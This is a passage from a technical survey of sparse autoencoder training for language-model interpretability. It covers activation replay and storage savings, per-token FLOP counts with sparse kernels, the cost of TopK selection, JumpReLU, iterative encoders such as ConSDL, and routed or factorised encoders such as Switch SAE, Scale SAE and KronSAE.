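Explained variance rose quickly as the stored set grew, then reached a plateau. Koriagin and colleagues define the plateau as within 0.5 percentage points of the best result for that width and budget. The table gives the number of different activations needed to reach it. Each range runs from the smallest tested set on the plateau to the next size tested.

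| Latents | 128 million training tokens | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8–16 million | 20–40 million | 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 16–32 million | 40–80 million | 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 80–160 million |
| 128,000 | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 160–320 million |

Across the grid, replay reduces storage by a factor of 4 to 64. Koriagin and colleagues usually report 8 to 64, using the lower end of each range. The narrowest dictionary saves the most: on 1.28 billion tokens, it needs about 160 GB of activations instead of 10.5 TB, while the widest needs at least 1.3 TB.

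At the largest training budget, the number of different activations needed doubles each time the dictionary's width doubles. For the three narrower dictionaries, that number stays the same when the budget doubles from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens. Once a dictionary has enough different activations, longer training only adds more passes over them.

To describe how repeated data loses value, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from research on language models trained on limited text. If a run uses N tokens in total and U different activations, the number of repetitions after the first pass is R = N/U − 1. The effective number of activations is

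N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* determines how quickly repetition stops helping. A repeated activation is worth almost as much as a new one while R is much smaller than R*. As R grows far beyond R*, N_eff approaches U × (1 + R*), so further passes add almost nothing.

In their fit, R* falls from about 24 at 16,000 latents to about 8 at 128,000, so repeating activations stops helping sooner in wider dictionaries. For the widest dictionary, eight passes over 160 million activations are equivalent to about 910 million new ones, and the fit predicts explained variance only about 0.3 percentage points lower than with 1.28 billion new activations. But 128 passes over 10 million activations are equivalent to only about 90 million new ones. The formula was fitted to explained variance, so it does not measure how many concepts a dictionary has learned.

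The plateau also appeared at an early and a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU in place of BatchTopK. The size of the set needed varied with the text, and a dictionary with 32,000 latents needed 80 million activations from mathematical text but 40 million from Python code. It also depends on the acceptable loss. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points doubles the number of activations that the widest dictionary needs at the middle budget. All the tests on other layers, models, activation rules and kinds of text used 32,000 latents. The main grid has only one run per setting, so chance may account for some of the differences between neighbouring set sizes.

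### What happens to the latents

Good reconstruction does not guarantee good latents, so Koriagin and colleagues ran further tests on 24 of the dictionaries, all trained on 640 million tokens. In one test, a language model describes each latent, and the score measures how well the descriptions predict when the latents are active. Scores were high for every set size. But to come close to their best scores, dictionaries of the two smaller widths needed two to four times as many activations as they needed for reconstruction to plateau, and those of the largest width needed twice as many. Another test measures how well a few latents can identify a given property of a text, and its results hardly changed with set size.

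Feature absorption occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a more general one. For example, a latent for words beginning with L might stay inactive on "lion" because another latent represents lions. A researcher who relied on the general latent would then miss some of the words. The results on absorption were mixed, but at 32,000 and 64,000 latents it tended to increase as the stored set grew, even though more varied data might be expected to reduce it. The changes were small, and no measure became sharply worse at the set sizes that Koriagin and colleagues recommend. The plateau in explained variance is therefore a reasonable guide to how much data to store, but it does not indicate which set gives the least absorption.

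None of these tests measures whether replay loses rare concepts. Repeating a stored set cannot teach a dictionary anything about a concept that the set does not contain. If a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that a set of U activations misses it completely is

(1 − p)^U

A rare concept may appear many times in one document and nowhere else, so a sample is usually more likely to miss it than if tokens were independent. Missing a rare concept barely affects explained variance, because the concept contributes to so few activations. Ghosh and colleagues found that latents keep changing after reconstruction error has levelled off, which is another reason to be cautious about choosing a set of activations by reconstruction alone.

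### Extrapolating to a million latents

Nobody has published a comparable experiment at a million latents. Koriagin and colleagues' widest dictionary needed 160 to 320 million different activations. If that number keeps growing in proportion to width, a dictionary eight times as wide would need roughly 1.3 to 2.6 billion. Storing them would take 10 to 21 TB instead of 66 TB, a 3- to 6-fold reduction, compared with the 64-fold reduction possible for a narrow dictionary.

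This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Extending the fitted formula instead to the same width and budget, with the same limit of 0.5 percentage points, gives a set of only about 0.6 billion activations and a saving of about 13 times. The estimates differ because the set needed grows more slowly with width in the fitted formula than in the measurements at the largest budget, where the formula is also less accurate for the narrowest and widest dictionaries. A short trial at the intended width would be safer than either estimate.

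Longer training would make replay more attractive. The running example may need 10 to 40 billion tokens to converge, and storing 40 billion different activations would take about 330 TB. If 1.3 to 2.6 billion different activations are still enough, as the results for narrower dictionaries suggest, replay would reduce that storage by a factor of 16 to 31.

A smaller set of activations would mainly hurt the learning of rare concepts, which are the main reason to train such a wide dictionary. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, the formula above gives about a 27% chance that a set of 1.3 billion activations misses it, compared with about 0.03% for 8 billion. Even when the smaller set contains the concept, it will usually have only one or two examples, and the dictionary may learn the details of those examples instead of the general pattern.

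### Which arrangement costs least

Replay also saves computation, because the language model generates each stored activation only once. Koriagin and colleagues compare it with streaming through the ratio

N × (C_gen + C_SAE) / (U × C_gen + N × C_SAE)

where C_gen is the computation needed to generate one activation and C_SAE is the computation needed to train the dictionary on it. They did not measure actual running times, but the ratio shows how strongly the benefit depends on width.

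Training takes roughly six FLOPs per weight and token if the program computes every latent. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million weights, so C_SAE is about 0.8 billion FLOPs, a tenth of the 8 billion needed to generate the activation. Replaying a set of activations 64 times reduces total computation more than ninefold. With 1,048,576 latents, C_SAE is about 52 billion FLOPs, and generating activations accounts for about 13% of the total. Replaying the set 3 to 6 times reduces total computation by about a tenth.

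For a single training run at this width, streaming is therefore likely to be cheapest. It needs almost no disk space, generates each activation only once and keeps all 8 billion examples different. Saving all the activations makes more sense when a team expects to train many dictionaries on the same layer and has cheap, fast disks, as Lieberum and colleagues did, or when the language model is as expensive to run as Kimi K2 Thinking. Replay suits a team that wants to reuse activations but cannot store them all, provided it can accept weaker coverage of rare concepts. Faster dictionary training would strengthen the case for storing activations, because generating them would then take a larger share of the total computation.

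## Why does the encoder take most of the computation, and what do sparse kernels save?

In an ordinary training step, nearly all of the Llama dictionary's 52 billion FLOPs per token go to latents that are inactive on that token. Sparse kernels skip most of this work, but the encoder still has to score every latent to find the 64 that score highest.

### Six matrix computations

A training step runs forward through the encoder and decoder, then backward from the reconstruction error. The backward half uses two gradients. The vector g has d entries and measures how the error changes with each entry of the reconstruction. The vector h has n entries and measures how the error changes with each pre-activation. It is zero for inactive latents, because a small change in a score that TopK discards has no effect. The whole step contains six matrix computations:

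| Computation | Formula | FLOPs per token, dense | FLOPs per token, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward: score the latents | W_enc(x − b) | 2 × n × d | 2 × n × d |
| Decoder forward: rebuild the activation | W_dec z | 2 × n × d | 2 × k × d |
| Decoder gradient | g zᵀ | 2 × n × d | 2 × k × d |
| Latent gradient: each latent's effect on the error | W_decᵀ g | 2 × n × d | 2 × k × d |
| Encoder gradient | h (x − b)ᵀ | 2 × n × d | 2 × k × d |
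| Pre-bias gradient: the effect of subtracting b | −W_encᵀ h | 2 × n × d | almost none |

In dense form, each computation takes one multiplication and one addition for every entry of an n × d matrix. These 2 × n × d FLOPs make up one dense pass. A training step takes six dense passes, or six FLOPs per weight in the dictionary.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports costs that match this count. With d = 768 and 12,288 latents, a dense pass takes 18.9 million FLOPs, and the paper's figure for training is 113.2 million per token, exactly six times as much. The figure is the same for ReLU and TopK, because keeping only k latents does not by itself reduce the arithmetic. The example PyTorch code in *Training SAEs* (Stevens, 2025), for instance, finds the k largest scores, builds a mask of n entries with ones in those k places, and multiplies the scores by the mask. The result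 still has n entries, nearly all zero, and an ordinary decoder multiplies every one of them by its weights.

### Computing only what the active latents need

Gao and colleagues avoid the wasted multiplications with two kernels. A dictionary with d = 2, four latents and k = 2 shows how they work. Suppose b is zero, the activation is (2, 4), and the encoder gives the latents scores of −1, 2, 0.5 and 1. TopK keeps the second and fourth latents, with values 2 and 1. The four decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3).

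The kernel DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. For the decoder forward pass, it receives the positions and values of the two active latents, fetches their decoder directions and adds them up:

2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 3) = (1, 5)

This takes four multiplications, while the dense product takes eight. The reconstruction differs from the activation by (−1, 1). Since the loss is the squared error, g is twice that difference, (−2, 2).

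MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two dense matrices but computes only chosen entries of the result. Here it computes the latent gradient, which is the dot product of each decoder direction with g. All four dot products would be (−2, 2, −2, 4), but the first and third latents are inactive, so the kernel computes only the 2 and the 4. Both are positive, so lowering either active latent would reduce the error.

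DenseSparseMatmul then computes the two weight gradients. The decoder gradient is g multiplied by each active latent's value, which gives (−4, 4) for the second latent and (−2, 2) for the fourth. The encoder gradient is the activation multiplied by each active latent's gradient, which gives (4, 8) and (8, 16). This token contributes no gradient to the other latents' weights.

Changing the order of operations reduces the computation for the pre-bias gradient without a special kernel. A simple program multiplies W_encᵀ by each token's h vector and adds the results. Since W_enc is the same for all tokens, the program can add the h vectors first and multiply once. For example, if two tokens have h vectors of (0, 2, 0, 4) and (0, 3, −1, 0), it multiplies W_encᵀ by their sum, (0, 5, −1, 4). A batch of 131,072 tokens then needs one dense matrix-vector multiplication instead of 131,072.

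The kernels also depend on how the decoder matrix is laid out in memory, because a GPU reads neighbouring numbers together. The usual layout stores the matrix row by row, so consecutive entries of one decoder direction are n numbers apart, which is 2 MB for the Llama dictionary in 16-bit format. Gao and colleagues store the matrix transposed, which puts all 4,096 entries of a decoder direction side by side in 8 KB.

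### From 52 GFLOPs per token to 9

A dense pass through the Llama dictionary takes 2 × 1,048,576 × 4,096 FLOPs, or 8.6 GFLOPs, per token. Six passes take 51.5 GFLOPs per token, or 4.1 × 10^20 FLOPs over 8 billion tokens.

With sparse kernels, the encoder forward pass still takes 8.6 GFLOPs per token. Each of the four computations limited to active latents takes 2 × 64 × 4,096 FLOPs, or about half a million, and the pre-bias gradient takes even less. Together, these five take about 2 million FLOPs, roughly 1/4,000 of the encoder forward pass. The total over 8 billion tokens falls to 6.9 × 10^19 FLOPs, which takes about 48 GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOPs per second, compared with 286 without sparse kernels.

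The saving is therefore at most sixfold, as Gao and colleagues calculate, and no improvement to the decoder can raise that limit. The encoder has no equivalent shortcut under TopK, because the program must compute every latent's score to find the highest ones. In the small example above, it had to compute the third latent's score of 0.5 before rejecting it. A routed encoder, which sends each token to only one part of the dictionary, can save more than sixfold, but it may miss latents in the other parts.

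With sparse kernels, the number of active latents, k, hardly affects the amount of arithmetic. Raising k from 64 to 256 would add about 6 million FLOPs per token, less than 0.1%. The remaining computation is still proportional to the dictionary's width, n. The kernels reduce the computation for any large dictionary by up to a factor of six, but doubling the width and training to convergence still takes about three times as much computation.

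With sparse kernels, the language model accounts for a much larger share of the total computation. Running Llama-3.1-8B to its middle layer takes about 7 GFLOPs per token, counting the weights in 16 layers, or 8 GFLOPs if the count includes half of the embedding weights. Dense dictionary training takes seven times as much computation as that forward pass, while training with sparse kernels takes nearly the same amount as the forward pass. Replaying stored activations three to six times would therefore reduce the total by about a third with sparse kernels, compared with only a tenth with dense training.

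The running time of dense training grows roughly in proportion to the arithmetic. On one H100, using batches of 4,096 activations from Gemma-2-2b, chanind-goodfire measured 0.127 seconds per step with 262,144 latents, 0.255 with twice as many and 0.384 with three times as many. With 1,048,576 latents, a step took 0.80 seconds in a version that recomputes some results to save memory. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens would take 18 days. Llama-3.1-8B should take longer because its activations have nearly twice as many dimensions as those of Gemma-2-2b.

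### Why a faster decoder gives a modest overall gain

Published speed-ups for the same software can differ by a factor of seven, depending on which part of the training step they cover. *Flash-SAE* (2026) is an open library of GPU kernels. With d = 4,096, 65,536 latents and k = 64, its decoder ran 13.6 times as fast as the PyTorch version, but its whole forward pass ran only 1.78 times as fast. The forward pass consists of two dense passes, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, so without a faster encoder the gain could not exceed twofold even if the decoder took no time. The library's estimate that training runs become nearly twice as fast is based on this forward-pass result, although a full training step includes more computation that could be saved.

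Sparse work is also slower per FLOP. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), from Sakana AI and Nvidia, explains that GPUs have specialised units for dense matrix multiplication, so a model that does less arithmetic can end up running no faster. In a dense multiplication, the GPU loads a block of weights once and uses it for many tokens. A sparse decoder fetches 64 different directions for each token from scattered places in memory, and performs only about one FLOP for every byte it reads.

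*Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton* shows where the advantage runs out. Triton is a programming language for GPU kernels, and the post compares a sparse decoder kernel written in it with dense multiplication, for 65,536 latents, d = 768 and batches of 32 tokens:

| Active latents | Share of the dictionary | Speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02% | 25.5× |
| 64 | 0.10% | 12.8× |
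| 256 | 0.39% | 5.0× |
| 1,024 | 1.56% | 1.7× |
| 4,096 | 6.25% | 0.6× |

The sparse kernel becomes slower than the dense one once somewhere between 2% and 6% of latents are active. Sakana AI reports that fewer than 5% of the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers are active on a given word, so these models are close to that threshold. The Llama dictionary is far below it, with 0.006% of its latents active. However, larger batches favour dense multiplication. With 256 tokens and 64 active latents, the sparse kernel's speedup fell from 12.8 to 7.7 times, and training batches contain thousands of tokens.

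At a million latents, the decoder's scattered reads still add little time. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the decoder forward pass fetches about 2.1 GB. An H100 can read roughly 3.35 TB per second, so this takes about 0.6 milliseconds, more than 100 times as long as the arithmetic alone. But the encoder forward pass takes about 88 milliseconds at 400 trillion FLOPs per second, so the decoder pass takes less than 1% as long.

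The optimiser is a bigger obstacle. Adam performs few FLOPs, which the sixfold limit leaves out, but at every step it reads each weight, its gradient and its two running averages, then writes back all but the gradient. In 32-bit format, that is 28 bytes for each of 8.6 billion weights, or 240 GB per step. At full memory bandwidth, an H100 takes about 72 milliseconds to move this much data, nearly as long as the encoder takes. If we count only arithmetic and the optimiser, sparse kernels would cut the step from about 600 to 160 milliseconds, less than a fourfold speedup. Splitting the dictionary across several GPUs divides both times equally, so the ratio stays the same. Larger batches help because Adam runs once per batch. With 131,072 tokens per batch, the update takes less than 3% as long as the encoder.

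Timings of complete training steps fit this picture. T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels*, which accompany a paper from the same company, include timings for dictionaries with 65,536 latents on activations of 2,304 numbers. The Triton kernels took 5.6 milliseconds per step at k = 32 and 8.0 at k = 128, while compiled PyTorch took 8.8 and 18.9. The PyTorch time grows strongly with k, which suggests that this version also fetches only the active latents and that the comparison is therefore between two sparse methods. The Triton kernels are 1.6 to 2.4 times faster because they combine steps that PyTorch runs separately. Quadrupling k lengthened the Triton step by less than half, so most of its time does not depend on the number of active latents.

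Optimizing the decoder further saves little time. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) merged the error calculation into OpenAI's Triton decoder kernel, which cut the step time by 5%, from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds. Their more useful result is a training objective that averages the error over reconstructions from the largest latent, the two largest, and so on up to 128, so that one dictionary works at many levels of sparsity. According to T-Tech, a step with this objective takes 43.9 milliseconds in plain PyTorch, more than twice the time of ordinary TopK, but 10.6 milliseconds in Triton. One run can replace the separate runs that a team would otherwise need for k = 32, 64 and 128.

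*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports training steps 2.9 times as fast with its best sparse decoder, in a test on a larger system of 128 GPUs. The dictionaries wrote to several layers, and k was 10. Part of the gain came from sending less data between GPUs. Among three versions with similar communication, the fastest sparse kernel took 38% less computing time than the version that still multiplied densely. That kernel fetches, scales and sums the decoder directions in a single operation, without writing intermediate results to memory.

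### The cost of choosing the largest scores

TopK performs almost no arithmetic, but it has to search all n scores for every token. On an H100, Choi and colleagues found that computing the latents of a 12,288-latent dictionary took 0.14 microseconds per token with ReLU and 0.37 microseconds with TopK, so selection took longer than scoring. A complete dense training step with TopK took 1.05 microseconds per token. If sparse kernels eliminated everything except scoring and selection, the step would still take 0.37 microseconds, a 2.8-fold gain instead of a sixfold one.

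Comparing scores should take a smaller share of the computation for the Llama dictionary. Scoring one latent takes 2 × d FLOPs, so it needs over five times as much arithmetic at d = 4,096 as at Choi and colleagues' d = 768, while comparing two scores takes the same work at either size. But a batch of 4,096 tokens still produces 4.3 billion scores, or pre-activations, which take up 8.6 GB in 16-bit format. An ordinary program writes them all to memory before TopK reads them back.

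A fused kernel combines scoring and selection in one operation. It computes the scores a block at a time, keeps the best candidates and discards the rest without writing them to the GPU's main memory. Flash-SAE works this way and reports modest gains in the encoder. Fusion removes the memory traffic but does not reduce the 8.6 GFLOPs of scoring.

Selection can also be made faster if occasional errors are acceptable. A two-stage method divides the latents into buckets, keeps the highest-scoring few in each, and then picks the k largest from those. It makes an error when a bucket contains more of the true top k than the program keeps. Suppose the 1,048,576 latents of the Llama dictionary fall at random into 4,096 buckets. Keeping one latent per bucket would lose, on average, about one of the correct 64 every two tokens. Keeping two would reduce the loss to about one every 400 tokens, and the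 final search would cover 8,192 scores instead of a million.

*A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) combines a method of this kind with the matrix multiplication on Google's TPU chips. Selection then took less time than the multiplication, and the overall speed-up was 6.7-fold. The paper's end-to-end cost breakdown is for a sparse transformer block, so it doesn't show how occasional selection errors would affect a dictionary's latents. Occasionally missing the 64th-largest latent should barely affect the reconstruction, but the errors could do more harm to a rare latent by removing some of its few training examples.

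### JumpReLU and L1 penalties

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which makes selection easier but sparse decoding harder, because a sparse decoder requires the number and positions of the active latents, and that number is no longer fixed.

*Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference* describes two ways of building this list. One counts the active latents first and reserves exactly enough memory, which forces the CPU to wait for the GPU's count. For 64 active latents out of 65,536, this reduces the decoder's speedup over dense multiplication from 12.8 to 1.9 times. The other skips the count and reserves a fixed number of places for every token. It is 7.0 times as fast as dense multiplication, but silently drops latents when a token has more than the limit. Checking for such tokens brings back the wait and lowers the speedup to 2.5 times. TopK does not have this problem.

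Sparse kernels also help less early in training, because dictionaries trained with JumpReLU or L1 penalties reach their final sparsity only gradually. According to Stevens, Anthropic recommends initializing a dictionary so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input, which helps prevent dead latents. That is about 1% of the Llama dictionary's width, a level at which the sparse kernel in the table above had lost most of its advantage. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes a remedy from earlier work on JumpReLU, which is to monitor the number of active latents and switch from dense to sparse decoding once it falls far enough.

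Using an L1 penalty with ReLU does not otherwise change the six-computation count. An inactive latent has a value of zero and receives no gradient from the penalty or the reconstruction error, so the backward pass can stay sparse. JumpReLU's thresholds need slightly more computation because their training signal comes from scores close to the threshold, including some just below it.

Some JumpReLU recipes deliberately give up part of the saving. The version that chanind-goodfire took from Anthropic adds a small loss on pre-activations, which raises scores that are below the threshold so that dead latents can recover. Nearly every latent then receives a gradient on every token, which makes the encoder gradient dense again. Two of the six passes are now dense instead of one, so the limit on the saving drops from sixfold to threefold. AuxK avoids the dense gradient. For the Llama dictionary,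 sparse computations for its 2,048 dead latents add less than 1% to the arithmetic.

### Encoders that search for the best latents

Iterative encoders bring back the per-activation search that an ordinary SAE avoids. They can find combinations of latents that reconstruct the activation better, but they need many dense passes instead of one.

Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time. It scores all latents against the activation, takes the best, subtracts its contribution and scores all latents again against what remains. In Choi and colleagues' tests with 12,288 latents, finding 128 active latents took 256 dense passes and 31 microseconds per token, compared with 0.37 microseconds for TopK. They kept the computation for training manageable by stopping after ten latents.

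Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, removes the encoder matrix altogether. It finds the latents with FISTA, an established algorithm that adjusts all of them together:

1. The program rebuilds the activation from the current values of the latents and measures the error.
2. It multiplies the error by every decoder direction to find which latents should rise or fall.
3. It adjusts the values, shrinks them all slightly towards zero, and sets any that would become negative to zero.
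4. After 30 rounds, it fixes the set of active latents and spends five more rounds correcting their values without the shrinkage.

Training took 1,397 million FLOPs per token, or 74 dense passes instead of six, and 10.45 microseconds instead of 1.05. But dictionaries trained from different random starting weights agreed more closely. Averaged over four language and vision models, the similarity of their decoder directions was 17.6% higher than the average for six other kinds of dictionary, and the agreement on when matching latents were active was 35.9% higher. Compared with the best alternative on each measure, similarity was 1.9% higher and agreement was 13.3% higher.

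Choi and colleagues did not test dictionaries wider than 12,288 latents, and one part of ConSDL would need much more computation at a million. To prevent duplicates, ConSDL compares every decoder direction with every other at each step, so the computation grows with the square of the width. This comparison accounted for three of the 74 dense passes in their language-model tests. For the Llama dictionary, with the same batch of 4,096 tokens, it would take 256 passes. A batch of 131,072 tokens would spread each comparison over more tokens, reducing it to eight passes and the total to 79, or about 680 GFLOPs per token.

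ConSDL takes 79 times as much computation as TopK with sparse kernels. Sparse kernels could speed up some of ConSDL's steps too, but each of the 30 FISTA rounds would still have to score every latent. If the computation needed to train to convergence grows as n^1.65, where n is the number of latents, the same computation could train a TopK dictionary about 14 times as wide. For a team looking for rare concepts, the wider dictionary is probably the better choice. ConSDL makes more sense for small dictionaries whose individual latents must be reproducible.

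## Can the encoder avoid scoring every latent?

Gao and colleagues hoped to avoid the dense encoder pass by using a mixture of experts. This design divides a network into parts and uses a small router to send each input to only one or a few of them. They expected it to slow the growth of training compute with dictionary width and make much larger dictionaries possible. Several groups have since built mixture-of-experts dictionaries. Others score fewer latents by building them from shared parts, or by scoring specific latents only when a more general one is active.

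### Sending each token to one expert

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the n latents among N experts. Each expert is a small TopK dictionary with its own encoder and decoder. Their design, the Switch SAE, processes an activation x in four steps:

1. The router computes one score per expert and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: p(x) = softmax(W_router(x − b_router)).
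2. It picks the expert with the highest probability, expert i.
3. That expert scores its own n/N latents, keeps the k largest and decodes them: E_i(x − b) = W_dec,i TopK(W_enc,i(x − b)).
4. The program multiplies the result by the router's probability and adds b back: x̂ = p_i(x) × E_i(x − b) + b.

The multiplication in step 4 lets the router learn. A small change in the router's weights usually leaves the choice of expert unchanged, so the choice gives no gradient. The probability changes smoothly, so the gradient reaches the router through it.

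A router could still send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. Mudide and colleagues therefore added a load-balancing loss:

L_balance = N × Σ f_i × P_i

Here f_i is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives to expert i. With 64 experts and an even division, both equal 1/64 and the loss is 1. If the router sent every token to the same expert with probability near 1, the loss would be almost 64. The training loss includes this term, weighted by α × d. In a sweep of α from 0.001 to 100, α = 3 worked best, although the reconstruction error did not depend much on α.

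Scoring one token takes about

2nd/N + 2Nd

The encoder can avoid scoring every latent if the dictionary is split into experts and a router chooses one for each token. If the Llama dictionary had 64 experts, each would have 16,384 latents. Encoding a token would take 134 million FLOPs for the chosen expert and half a million for the router, compared with 8.6 billion for the full encoder. Memory for pre-activations would shrink 64-fold, from 8.6 GB to 134 MB for a batch of 4,096 tokens.

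Adding experts makes the first term smaller and the second larger, and the sum is lowest when N = √n. For the Llama dictionary, that means 1,024 experts with 1,024 latents each, at 17 million FLOPs per token. With N = √n, making the dictionary four times as wide only doubles the scoring computation per token. This is the asymptotic improvement Gao and colleagues had in mind, but experts that narrow would probably work badly because they need copies of each other's latents.

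The running time falls much less than the arithmetic, because Adam still has to update every weight at every step. With batches of 4,096 tokens, this update takes nearly as long as the full encoder, so even eliminating the encoder's running time would make the step only about twice as fast. With 131,072 tokens per batch, the combined time for arithmetic and the optimiser would fall 25-fold, from about 2.9 seconds to 0.12. The sparse decoder's scattered memory reads, previously negligible, would then take a noticeable share of the time.

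### Equal computation and equal width

Mudide and colleagues ran their main tests on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where d = 768, with about 820 million training tokens. Their two comparisons of the designs gave opposite results.

In a comparison at equal computation, the ordinary dictionaries had 24,576 latents, and the Switch SAEs had 2, 4 or 8 experts with 24,576 latents each, for up to 196,608 in total. At sparsities from 8 to 128 active latents, every Switch SAE had a lower reconstruction error than TopK, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions did less harm to its predictions. The improvement grew with the number of experts. In separate runs with 32 active latents, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK with about a tenth of the computation. But a dictionary with eight experts of this size has eight times as many weights to store and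 update as an ordinary one.

In the equal-width comparison, every dictionary had 24,576 latents in total, which the Switch SAEs divided among 16 to 128 experts. The Switch SAEs took 16 to 128 times less computation per token but were consistently worse than TopK, though still mostly better than ReLU dictionaries. The gap to TopK narrowed as dictionaries grew, which is encouraging for much wider ones.

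Another equal-width test used 8 experts and k = 64, and covered more places and a larger model. The table gives the explained variance for some of the results.

| Activations | Latents | TopK | Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 65,536 | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 24,576 | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 24,576 | 84.6% | 80.3% |
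| GPT-2 small, layer 8, feedforward output | 24,576 | 78.2% | 73.3% |

Mudide and colleagues conclude that routing barely affects reconstruction of the residual stream and does more harm elsewhere. They see this contrast partly because TopK already reconstructs the residual stream well. Compared with TopK, the Switch SAE leaves about 15% more variance unexplained on Gemma's residual stream, 22% more on GPT-2's feedforward outputs and 28% more on GPT-2's attention outputs.

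None of these results is a measured speed-up. A post also titled *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with equal computation per step, Switch SAEs matched a fully trained TopK dictionary in under a fifth of the steps. In the comments, a reader pointed out that the released code scored every expert's latents and then masked out those belonging to experts the router had not chosen. The reconstruction results should hold for a program that skips the unchosen experts, but the FLOP savings are calculated, and the released code did not achieve them.

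### Why experts learn the same latents

Mudide and colleagues attribute the loss at equal width to duplicate latents across experts. Concepts do not divide neatly into groups that never occur together. For example, a latent for past-tense verbs is useful in both court judgments and recipes. If the router sends judgments to one expert and recipes to another, each expert needs its own copy of that latent.

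The waste was estimated by counting latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. TopK dictionaries had almost none, while the share in Switch SAEs was 5% to 10%. It rose with more experts and fell when more latents were active. For the Llama dictionary, 10% would be about 105,000 latents. Near-duplicates below the threshold also became more common, so the true waste may be larger.

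According to Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4, losing a tenth of the latents in a dictionary of about a million reduces the variance explained by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is a small loss for a 64-fold reduction in scoring. However, the share of latents wasted on duplicates depends on the size of the experts. If each of 64 experts needs the same 1,000 common concepts, the surplus copies would take up 6% of the Llama dictionary. If the dictionary were instead split into 1,024 experts of 1,024 latents each, those concepts would take up all but 24 of the latents in each one.

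Duplication harms interpretation more than reconstruction. If three experts each have a latent for the same concept, each copy is active on only some of the concept's occurrences. A researcher who turns one copy down changes the model's behaviour only on the tokens that reach that expert. Mudide and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that duplicates may complicate steering a model or tracing its computations. They did run automated checks of how well descriptions of latents predict their activity. At equal width, predictions based on the descriptions caught more of the texts on which a latent was active, but also included more false positives.

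Splitting a concept's examples between experts matters most when the concept is rare. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens gives the Llama dictionary about eight examples in 8 billion tokens. If the router divides them evenly between two experts, each has four to learn from. Dead latents are also harder to identify, because each of 64 experts processes only about 156,000 tokens out of every 10 million. The usual test for dead latents would need a sample 64 times as large to give each latent the same number of chances to activate. Mudide and colleagues used no method to prevent dead latents and expect that larger models may require one.

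### Several experts for each token

If a token can use two experts, one can represent common grammar and the other the subject of the text, so fewer concepts need copies in several experts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a dictionary, the Scale SAE, in *Beyond Redundancy*. The router picks the e most probable experts, TopK chooses the k highest-scoring latents across all of them, and the final output is the sum of the experts' outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities. Scoring takes about 2end/N + 2Nd FLOPs. For the Llama dictionary, using two of 64 experts would take 0.27 GFLOPs per token, twice as much as using one.

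Xu and colleagues also pushed the latents within each expert apart. They split each encoder direction into the expert's average direction and a remainder, then multiplied the remainder by 1 + ω, where ω is a number learned in training. The learned value was always positive, which amplifies the differences between the latents.

The design was tested at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents. For each token, the router selected 2 of 64 experts, 4 of 128 or 8 of 256, and in each case the selected experts contained 768 latents in total. With 32 to 128 latents active, reconstruction error was 37% to 43% lower than with the next-best design. The share of near-duplicate latents was up to 99% lower than in earlier mixture-of-experts dictionaries. Most of the improvement came from going from one active expert to two.

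The comparison with ordinary dictionaries is weak, because Xu and colleagues matched them by computation and gave them only 768 latents, the same as the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activations. The matching also leaves out the router, which has to score 256 directions when there are 256 experts, a third as many as the latents. The comparison with the Switch SAE, which had the same total width, is more informative. It also shows that routing can fail when experts are narrow, since the Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 latents did not beat even the 768-latent TopK dictionary.

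Some latents still duplicated each other. For the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, the most active latents included two in the same expert that both represented the company Apple. Another expert contained latents for plural nouns, plants and fruits, so it had not specialised in one kind of concept.

### Building latents from shared parts

KronSAE, a design that Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, has no router. It divides the dictionary into h groups called heads. Each head has r base directions and s extension directions, and every pair of one base and one extension forms a latent, so n = h × r × s. If the two scores are u and v, the latent's pre-activation is

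√(u × v) if both are positive, and 0 otherwise.

With scores of 4 and 1, for instance, it is 2. TopK then selects from all n latents as usual.

The encoder computes h(r + s) scores by matrix multiplication instead of n. With r = s = 4, each head produces 16 latents from 8 scores, which halves the scoring compute for the Llama dictionary to 4.3 GFLOPs per token. With r = s = 16, scoring would take an eighth of the original compute. The encoder also has fewer weights. The 4 × 4 version would shrink the whole dictionary from 8.6 to 6.4 billion weights and so reduce the optimiser's work, which routing does not. But the program still forms a million pre-activations per token and searches them all, so the memory and compute needed for those steps remain.

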